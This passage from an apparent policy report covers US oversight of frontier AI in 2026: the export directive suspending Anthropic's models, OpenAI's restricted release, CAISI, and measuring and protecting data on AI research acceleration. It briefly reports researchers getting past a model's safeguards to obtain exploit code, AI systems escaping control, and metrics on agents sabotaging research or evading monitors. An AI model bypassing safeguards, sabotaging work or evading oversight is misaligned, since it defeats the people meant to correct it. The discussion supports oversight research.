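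Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter cited national security but gave no details of the danger. The company later said the government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic replied that this ability was not unusual. It reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. The government didn't publish any evidence in reply. The Next Web mentioned anonymous claims that officials feared a China-linked group might reach Mythos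 through the bypass. If that was the real worry, the comparison with weaker models doesn't fully address it, because a bypass that exposes one minor ability might later expose a more dangerous one.

The directive's legal basis is also unpublished. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely source. Under that law, Commerce can privately inform a company by letter that it needs an export licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security called the directive's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national worldwide and a product that had faced no export controls before.

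The directive does not formally contradict clause (c) of Executive Order 14409, because that clause rules out licensing under the order and Commerce appears to have acted under a separate statute. This made little practical difference to Anthropic, since the government had still imposed a licensing requirement that took a commercial model off the market with almost no notice.

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the models' abilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials, but others made the decisions. Transformer reports that former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and several business leaders competed to influence the president. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

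On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. There were more than 100 of these companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

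### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI had been working with the administration since before the directive to Anthropic and had already shown the White House what the model could do. The government then asked OpenAI not to release the model to everyone at once.

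Quartz (2026) reported that the request came from the National Cyber Director's office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Access would start with about 20 partners, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving them "customer by customer".

The limited release began on 26 June, the same day the government approved access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's selected organisations. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented its arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. According to Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI still objected to it, writing that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users who need them, including cyber defenders.

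The administration cleared a broad launch on 7 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly two days later, after a thirteen-day restriction.

This episode resembles the order's plan for trusted partners, but the voluntary framework wasn't due until August, so there were no agreed rules for choosing customers or deciding when the limited period should end. The order also describes developers collaborating with the government to select partners, whereas in Altman's account the government could approve or reject each one.

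OpenAI could have refused, and nobody has reported that an official threatened the company. But it had just seen Commerce force a competitor's product offline, and its executives had to guess what might happen if they refused. Semafor called the order's reviews "nominally voluntary", which seems a fair description of the request to OpenAI as well.

### The August framework

A White House official said the government had completed the framework by its deadline and was discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The administration did not release the text, and CBS News reported in September that it remained hidden. Protect Democracy has requested the text under FOIA.

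The unpublished terms might settle several questions that the order left open, including whether there is a minimum period of access, whether the government may use a model for its own hacking, what happens when the NSA and a developer disagree about whether a model is covered, and whether CAISI runs any of the tests. Transformer reported that CAISI would play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, which would make its absence from the order less important. Nobody outside the process can confirm that report without seeing the terms.

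Based on public information, the framework appears to be withheld rather than classified. Officials might have good reasons to remove some details, such as staff names or the way a company delivers its model to a secure computer, and some parts could even be classified despite the order's wording. But the White House has not publicly distinguished those parts from ordinary terms such as deadlines and the handling of disputes.

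### Who runs CAISI?

CAISI lost one director, Collin Burns, before the order and another, Chris Fall, after it, which left the head of NIST in charge. Transformer attributes Burns's removal after four days in the job partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

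A change in CAISI's reporting line could matter more than its new name. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press about CAISI's informal reporting to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals, and the conversations they described were still going on. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI, so the arrangement may be looser or firmer than they described.

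CAISI formally reports to NIST, which reports to the commerce secretary. An informal line to the White House doesn't change that structure, but it gives CAISI staff a second group of officials to satisfy. If a White House aide asked for a softer finding about an American model, the request might leave no order or letter for an inspector to find later. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

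Caroline Siegel Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who could make policy in the public's interest. Other critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Supporters of the change thought that being closer to Trump could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a better-funded office can still be pressured over what it reports.

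### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

In September 2026 Trump obtained a voluntary safety accord from six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. He asked the industry for "tremendous self-policing". On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to help the government coordinate with companies and others, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

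Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. In May, the National Cyber Director's office tried and failed to have the order place an evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, but by the autumn Clayton was leading the government's talks with developers. The task force negotiates commitments and is not a testing centre, and nothing published shows that Clayton has taken over CAISI's evaluations.

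The accord contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the companies had agreed to. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | An auditor from outside the company |
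| 31 December 2026 | A public plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum company standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | An attempt to have independent board members meet and check compliance |

It is easy to verify whether a company has formally met these commitments, for example whether it has an auditor on 31 December. Meeting them shows less about whether its models are safe, because the deadlines don't cover when an auditor must finish its work, and the last one commits a company only to "aim" at a meeting. The pledges remain voluntary, and by November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor them.

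The accord nevertheless covers risks that Executive Order 14409 leaves out. The order deals with how a model can help a hacker, while the accord followed alarming reports of AI systems that had escaped their makers' control. An external auditor could examine such problems inside a company without government staff having to classify anything. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but is not one of the accord's six signatories, so the accord and CAISI's programme cover overlapping but different sets of companies.

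### Is central control a good idea?

The administration's case for bringing model testing closer to the White House and the security agencies is strongest on cyberattacks. The NSA knows which flaws matter, already works with secret information and can compare a model with what foreign hackers do. A dangerous model also concerns many departments at once. Banks need the Treasury's attention, hospitals and power companies need help from CISA, and someone has to keep these agencies from giving developers conflicting instructions. The White House calls this coordination a "whole-of-government effort." CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* describes plans to coordinate without new rules, which would let the government react faster than a regulator with a long rulebook could.

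Critics doubt that the right agencies are in charge. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* questioned the decision to have the Treasury lead a new clearinghouse for software flaws while departments with more cyber expertise only advise. According to horizonlaunchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the National Cyber Director's office reportedly led much of the order's drafting, but it has only a few dozen staff and recently lost some who worked on AI. Lawfare asked whether the office, which Congress created to coordinate cyber policy, is structured to handle AI risks that extend well beyond cybersecurity.

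Others worry about what happens to expertise outside the security agencies. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne and a former Obama administration lawyer, told Axios that CAISI's absence from the order was "hard to ignore". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, pointed to departing talent and to how quickly policy can change with the president's views. He also noted that developers have a financial interest in advertising how powerful their models are, which gives the government another reason to be able to check those claims itself.

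The events of the summer support the critics on one point in particular: control moved towards the White House but remained split among several bodies. Commerce sent the directive to Anthropic, two White House offices made the request to OpenAI, the NSA designates covered models, the Treasury shares the lead on the framework, and the Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force. A developer could have satisfied one of these bodies and still been surprised by another, the problem central control is supposed to solve.

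The administration could reply that it was improvising. Mythos appeared in April, the order came eight weeks later, and the framework was unfinished when both disputes arose. Officials also reversed themselves fairly quickly, restoring Anthropic's models after 18 days and clearing OpenAI's in less than two weeks. A slower, more formal process might have kept a harmless model off the market for longer, or allowed a dangerous one to be released while legal disputes continued.

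Anthropic itself said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Such a process would require the government to explain its evidence, at least to the company concerned, which the letter of 12 June did not do. It would also give CAISI's test results a defined role in the decision, so that their influence wouldn't depend on which adviser had last spoken to the president.

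## Does data about AI acceleration enter this system?

Data about AI acceleration may enter this system, but only when a developer chooses to provide it. None of the published federal arrangements for testing frontier models requires a company to report how much AI is speeding up its own research. OpenAI and Anthropic both released figures on this in 2026, which CAISI can read, but there is no public evidence that it holds any data beyond what is public.

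### What a government would need to collect

To find out whether AI had begun to speed up its own development, a government would need at least four measurements from each developer:

1. the share of research tasks that AI completes without help;
2. the change in what researchers produce, such as how many experiments each one runs or, better, how quickly the company's models improve;
3. the computing power that the company gives to AI agents doing research;
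4. the gap between the company's best internal model and the best one it has released.

The first measurement doesn't translate directly into speed, because the work that AI can't do still takes as long as before. If a share *p* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes *S* times faster:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

Suppose AI does half of the work at Northmoor, the invented developer from earlier, and does it ten times faster. Northmoor's research then runs only about 1.8 times as fast. If AI does 90% of the work at that speed, research runs about 5.3 times as fast. Automating the last few human steps can therefore speed up research more than automating many earlier ones, and companies have a strong incentive to do it. Anthropic has reported that about 80% of the time in Claude's sessions is spent waiting for a person to respond.

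The fourth measurement shows how out of date an outsider's view is. If Northmoor's internal model can already do what its public model will do in six months, anyone testing the public model is measuring what the company could do six months ago.

### Proposals for reporting it

The longest list of possible metrics comes from Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), who defined fourteen in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They also judged how hard each would be to collect and how sensitive the results would be. These eight bear most directly on acceleration:

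| Metric | Definition | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Research tests | AI's scores on tasks such as replicating a paper or choosing which idea to try | Low |
| Staff views | Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Low |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance | Low to moderate |
| Researcher time | Hours spent on each activity, recorded by software | Low to moderate |
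| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of all research spending | Moderate |
| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Moderate to high |
| High-stakes decisions | How far AI shaped choices such as launching a training run | High |
| Compute distribution | Computing power used for training, experiments, internal agents and customers | High |

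Chan and colleagues recommended that governments develop confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals. They suggested it for the last four metrics in the table, which are also those companies are least likely to publish unprompted. The less sensitive metrics have a different problem, because companies will probably advertise strong results and may leave out weak ones.

Even a full set of these figures could mislead. Most of them record automation that has already happened. If one human task is holding up the rest, automating it could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the metrics. The companies would also collect most of the data themselves, and one that feared government intervention could understate how much it had automated. Chan and colleagues suggested that independent organisations check the results.

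In November 2026, researchers at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, proposed that CAISI set a reporting standard. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) is mainly about the risk that companies will delegate research to AI agents until no human is left in the process. It argues that familiar measures, such as the share of code that AI writes, are close to their ceiling or soon will be. Anthropic's share is already above 90%, so it can't rise much further however much the work changes.

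They proposed that companies report, among other things:

- how independently AI does each type of research task, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy);
- how much computing power agents can spend on their own experiments without asking anyone;
- what share of deliberately planted flaws gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers;
- how long people take to review and fix a problem after an agent causes it;
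- which decisions the company reserves for people, and any cases in which an agent made one anyway.

The first item would include a warning for any line of research in which AI leads every task, because company-wide averages can hide such a line. Suppose Northmoor has ten equally large lines of research, and AI leads all of the work in one and none in the other nine. The company can truthfully report that AI leads 10% of its research, even though people already only supervise the work in one line.

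The planted flaws and response times measure human control more than speed, but they would help a government decide how much to worry about a given speed-up. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

Under the proposal, CAISI would convene a task force to write the standard quickly. Companies could then report to the government confidentially, publish the information in safety reports that state laws already require, or both. Pistillo and colleagues also wanted outside assessors to check the reports, and doubted that voluntary arrangements would be enough in the long run.

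### What OpenAI published

OpenAI has voluntarily released some of this information. Its report *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers how much its researchers use AI agents, how they work with them and what the research organisation produces. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. In October, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

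The percentages apply only to tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. If researchers had 1,000 tasks of two to four hours and gave 300 to agents, a 46% success rate would mean that agents completed 138, or about 14% of the total.

OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. For example, if agents always complete 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones, raising the share of routine tasks from 26% to 72% doubles the overall success rate from 23% to 46%, though the agents haven't improved. Researchers who trust the agents more may also give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Both effects are plausible, and the published rates aren't enough to separate them.

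Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. An average across all research would hide that difference, and the weaker area could delay work in the stronger one.

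Other figures show how much OpenAI uses its agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. The median researcher's daily use in October was worth $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Both figures measure activity, so they rise even when an agent's work isn't useful. They also don't show what share of OpenAI's computing power goes to automated research, which is closer to what a government would want to know.

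Researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model. But for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Codex's help may be more important than the success rates, because choosing good ideas is one of the jobs people had kept.

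OpenAI described some of its methods in an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded sessions whose outcome was uncertain. People had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two sets of success rates don't form a single trend.

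The September report also shows why the number of experiments is a weak measure of acceleration. Each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Codex use rose alongside this increase, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly, which allows more experiments even without better AI.

To check the success rates, an outsider would need the agents' session logs, the classifier's result for each one, and a record of the tasks researchers kept for themselves, all of which remain inside the company. OpenAI has said that it and its competitors should be required to track their progress publicly, and that it will keep publishing even if nobody requires it. It also said it would balance openness against security and proprietary information, and in November it gave no date for its next update. OpenAI can therefore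 change the measure or stop publishing at any time.

Anthropic's main published figure is a share of all the work, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on delegated tasks. OpenAI's higher figure doesn't show that it has automated more. In August, according to The Rundown AI, Anthropic said Claude "led" 26% of its AI research, up from less than 1% six months earlier. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad request while a person supervises. Anthropic weights the tasks by how much human working time they take, and Claude supplies some of the ratings.

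### Testing a model and measuring a company

An outside evaluator can test how good a model is at AI research, for example by giving it a slow training program to improve and comparing the result with a human expert's. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of work on public models, done for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI. CAISI could do the same with the models it already receives, including unreleased ones. Its predecessor and the British institute covered AI development in their published tests of two models in late 2024.

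Such tests don't show how much faster the developer is working. Real research involves vague goals, unfamiliar code and waiting for computers, and a model that does well on tidy tasks may help less with untidy ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark extrapolations of the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios depend on how Naam matched the models and tests, but errors close to that size would make benchmarks a poor substitute for company records.

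METR has also attempted the harder measurement, working with Anthropic's help for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined test results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

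The internal records helped METR estimate how fast models were improving and find a cause for the acceleration. Models might improve faster because a company has bought more chips, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. An outsider with access only to the public models could have noticed them improving faster but would have struggled to rule out more chips as the cause.

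The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR had no control group, since nobody can repeat the year at Anthropic without AI. The finding also concerns tasks with clear answers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is broader than what METR measured.

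This exercise was unusually open, but the public still saw little of the underlying evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its overall conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety was dropped partway through.

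METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. Anthropic's public wording accurately described its central estimate, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But readers could easily have taken "not yet" to mean that the company was further from doubling its research speed than it was.

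The difference mattered because Anthropic uses such estimates to decide when its research needs stronger precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A government with only the public report would have had less reason to ask whether they had.

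### Four possible channels

Acceleration data could have reached the government through Biden's 2024 memorandum, CAISI's agreements with developers, the June 2026 executive order or the White House accord. Their published terms treat the two kinds of measurement differently:

| Channel | A model's research ability | A company's actual speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 memorandum, replaced in June 2026 | Asked for in part | Silent |
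| CAISI's agreements | Permitted | Probably permitted |
| Executive Order 14409 | Silent | Silent |
| White House accord | Silent | Silent |

The 2024 memorandum came closest to requiring data about AI acceleration. It directed CAISI's predecessor to test whether a model could automate the development of other dangerous models. An evaluator could have done that by giving the model a set of research tasks, without learning anything about how fast the model's developer was working. The replacement memorandum doesn't assign this test to anyone.

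CAISI's agreements are the most promising channel that remains. NIST said in May 2026 that they support information-sharing and should give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. Knowing about Northmoor's threefold speed-up would help with both. NIST also described the agreements as flexible enough to respond to rapid advances. A CAISI scientist could presumably ask Northmoor for the figure, though the company could refuse. But NIST didn't mention acceleration data, and the text of the agreements isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has agreed to provide it.

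Executive Order 14409 is much narrower because its threshold for a "covered frontier model" depends only on hacking ability. Suppose Northmoor's model, Heron, can complete 80% of the company's day-long research tasks unaided, and Northmoor uses thousands of copies to develop its successor. Suppose also that the NSA's secret test has 50 hacking tasks and a threshold of 31, and Heron solves 12. Heron isn't a covered model, so the order's provisions on early government access and trusted partners don't apply. Northmoor doesn't have to tell anyone what Heron is doing, and the government may not learn of it until the successor proves to be very good at hacking.

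In practice, a model that good at research would probably also be good at hacking, since both require skill with software. OpenAI reported in September that its Astra model, also used for research, had shown preliminary signs of critical cyber capabilities. The order might therefore cover many of the models that matter for acceleration, but only because of their hacking ability. The government would still test them for hacking, and the order's text does not call for the developer's research records.

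The timing of government access leaves another gap. The Federal Register text ties early access to a planned release to trusted partners, so if Northmoor keeps Heron for its own researchers, there is no release to trigger that access. Companies may be slowest to release the models that speed up research the most, and the order sets no fixed point at which the government sees them. The unpublished August framework could include further provisions, although the order does not call for them.

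The White House accord's published commitments don't mention data about AI acceleration. An auditor inside Northmoor could examine how much research was being done by AI if the company put that in the audit's scope, but the published commitments don't include passing the results to CAISI.

California law goes a little further. Chan and colleagues note that it requires large frontier developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Northmoor would have to explain its approach to those risks, but it could do so without revealing that its research had become three times as fast.

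No public evidence shows that CAISI holds acceleration data, but it may have some. Developers may have briefed its staff privately, and the agreements could contain undisclosed reporting terms. Still, when Pistillo and colleagues proposed in November that CAISI create a reporting standard, they wrote that companies disclosed such information voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own metrics. The best-documented transfer of detailed acceleration data to an outsider was from Anthropic to METR, a private organisation with no power to act on what it learned.

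## How well would classification protect such data?

Classification would make the government's copy of AI acceleration data harder to steal, but it would do almost nothing to protect the original on the developer's own systems. Suppose an official classifies as Secret a CAISI estimate that uses Northmoor's threefold speed-up. The estimate is then stored on a network with no connection to the internet, and only cleared people who need it for their work can open it. But the speed-up figure is still in a spreadsheet, a slide deck and a few dozen chat messages at Northmoor, and a thief could steal it from there instead.

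### The case for classifying it

A rival with a full record of how Northmoor achieved its speed-up would know which methods to copy and which to avoid. If Northmoor spent $50 million learning that its agents can't yet plan a long training run, a rival who read that result could save the money. A foreign government could also use the figures to see how far ahead Northmoor is, which would help it decide whether to catch up by research or by theft.

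The argument for classification is stronger if several developers report to CAISI, because only CAISI would have a detailed comparison of their figures. A thief couldn't get that comparison by breaking into Northmoor, so guarding the government's copy would help protect it.

Developers might also share more if they knew that a leaker faced a long prison sentence. Anthropic's dealings with METR offer some support for this, since the company showed METR evidence that it kept out of the published report, although that arrangement didn't depend on classification. No developer has publicly said it would give CAISI acceleration data if the government classified it.

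### Foreign intelligence services

Classification adds isolated networks, background checks on staff, and rules on who may carry what into a room. These are serious obstacles for a foreign intelligence service, which has time, money and skilled hackers, and can recruit insiders. CAISI's ordinary office systems presumably have fewer of these protections.

They protect only one of the two copies. Let *c* be the chance that the service steals the figure from the company in a given year, and *g* the chance that it steals it from the government. If the two are independent, the chance that it gets the figure from at least one of them is

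$$P = 1 - (1-c)(1-g)$$

With invented risks of 20% for Northmoor and 5% for CAISI, the total risk is 24%. If classification cuts CAISI's risk from 5% to 1%, the total falls only to 20.8%, and even a perfectly secure government copy would leave it at 20%. No company holds CAISI's comparison of several developers, so the same measure would cut the total risk for that comparison from 5% to 1%.

Foreign governments also try to recruit people entrusted with secrets. The Justice Department has charged two Chinese nationals who, according to the FBI, were trying to recruit American service members. Vetting makes recruitment harder, but someone who holds classified files is a more obvious target than a statistician at a measurement laboratory.

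### Criminal intruders

Criminal hackers usually break in over the internet, so an isolated network is a good defence against them. It doesn't protect the business software that a developer uses every day, as an intrusion at Anthropic showed in October 2026.

The intruders were researchers from Cathedral, a security start-up, working under a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find flaws. According to Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, they tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Their AI agents then turned to other companies' software, which Anthropic used for sales, personnel and administration, and found a way into it within twelve hours.

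Cathedral's draft report lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Anthropic confirmed that the researchers reached a limited set of systems, including ones with some business contacts and basic user account records. It said they did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

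Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. It had found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national-security implications and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, a security executive at the software company Cognition who reviewed the draft for the Washington Post, thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

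Nobody has reported that the researchers saw acceleration data, but the systems they reached could easily contain it. A company can keep its model weights in a few well-guarded places, whereas people write "we're now running experiments three times as fast" in a chat message or say it in a recorded meeting. A developer can therefore protect its weights, which are its most valuable asset, and still fail to protect a figure like Northmoor's.

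Outsiders can also gain access through an evaluator. In April 2026, a group reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview using the credentials of someone at a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity extended beyond the contractor's systems. The incident supports stricter rules for anyone who tests models, including CAISI, but a contractor can make its logins more secure without classifying anything.

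### Insiders

Classification addresses the risk from insiders, who already have authorized access to the building, through background checks, limits on who may see each file, and heavier criminal penalties. These measures apply to people who work with the government's copy. Northmoor's product designers, cleaners and executives don't receive security clearances when CAISI marks its own file Secret.

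In October 2026 FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the complaint against him. On 30 September OpenAI found a recorder plugged into the back of a conference-room television. Office cameras had shown Alfozan near the room half a dozen times that month, though he was not authorized to enter it. The company put a camera inside, which recorded him checking behind the television. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

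The device was allegedly meant to record conversations, which that statement doesn't cover. The complaint doesn't describe how Alfozan might have wanted to use the recordings, and neither OpenAI nor the FBI has said publicly whether the device captured anything useful. Executives discussing their research plans might mention how much work the company's agents now do, so this kind of spying could expose acceleration data without anyone accessing a computer.

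It is unclear whether a foreign government was involved. Prosecutors say Alfozan was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for Alfozan's wife and son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). His lawyer said the official was related to his wife by marriage, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to a single charge of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He was free on bond by 25 November, according to Combs's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

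Foreign governments have allegedly used employees of American technology companies before. In *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*, the Justice Department accuses the defendants of giving Saudi officials private information about Twitter users. Classification could have prevented the alleged recording at OpenAI only if the executives had talked in a secure government facility or their own office had met the same standard.

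The government could try to extend classification to the original data by hiring Northmoor to do its research under a classified contract. The company would then have to keep its logs on approved systems, and its engineers would need clearances to read the results of their own experiments. That would secure the data properly, but it would turn much of a commercial laboratory into a defence contractor.

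### Competitors

Classification would deter people from leaking government files that a competitor could learn from. It would also stop competitors from getting those files through FOIA requests, though Exemption 4 should already prevent that for data the developer supplied.

Most of what competitors learn about each other probably doesn't pass through the government. They hire each other's researchers, use each other's products and talk to the same suppliers. Some allegedly get stolen files. In 2024, the Justice Department charged a Google engineer with copying the company's AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly affiliated with AI companies in China. The alleged theft was from Google's own network, so classifying a government copy of the data would not have prevented it.

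### Officials who misuse what they see

Classification is much better at controlling who may read a file than what an authorised reader does with it. An official who knew that Northmoor had pulled ahead could buy shares in one of its suppliers, favour a friend's company, or press Northmoor for a concession at a bad moment. A smaller group of readers and a record of who opened the file would help investigators find someone who leaked it or traded on it, but would do little to stop a senior official from openly using it as leverage.

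Developers have reason to fear retaliation from the government. A federal judge concluded that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Some people also asked whether the Pentagon's dispute with the company had influenced the June export controls, but the administration's allies denied that it had. Neither episode involved acceleration data, but a company that fears retaliation may worry more about officials reading its figures than about officials leaking them.

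Officials also change jobs. Yildirim notes that Gavin Kliger, one of Cathedral's founders, had been the Pentagon's chief data officer and was reportedly involved in its falling-out with Anthropic. There is no public evidence that Cathedral used government information in its test. Classification offers some protection when officials leave, because the nondisclosure agreement that comes with a clearance still binds them.

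### The government's own record

The government has also lost secrets that it guarded much more closely than CAISI guards its files. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing NSA hacking tools. The Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core* says the agency's main hacking unit lost a large share of its collection, including three complete tool kits. The unit had once kept much of its material only in safes because its work was so sensitive.

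How the Shadow Brokers got the tools is still publicly unknown. Fortune (2016) reported that investigators at first favoured the theory that an operative had carelessly left them on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them. That doesn't easily explain why the group also had slide presentations and other files that nobody used for hacking. The tool kits were complete, which suggested that an insider could have carried them out on a memory stick. Fifteen months into the investigation, officials still didn't know whether a hacker, an insider or both were responsible, and by July 2019 they had not publicly identified anyone.

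None of the leaked files dated from later than 2013, so more than two and a half years may have passed between the theft and its discovery, though the thieves could also have taken old files more recently. Either way, the old tools were still dangerous. De Tomas Colatin's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* records that attackers used one of them, EternalBlue, in the WannaCry attack of 2017. Hospitals in several countries had to turn patients away after attacks that used the stolen tools.

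While looking for the source of the Shadow Brokers leak, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had taken secret material home for about twenty years. His house, car and unlocked shed held 50 terabytes of data from 1996 to 2016, according to SecurityWeek's *Mystery of NSA Leak Lingers as Stolen Document Case Winds Up*. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Kaspersky tip led to NSA arrest* gives an estimate of roughly 500 million pages. The NSA learned of the material from a Russian security company, not from its own monitoring. Martin pleaded guilty to keeping the material, and the authorities have never publicly linked him to the Shadow Brokers.

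The NSA has since increased its monitoring of employees, though its security director said in 2019 that the risk from insiders "will never be down to zero".

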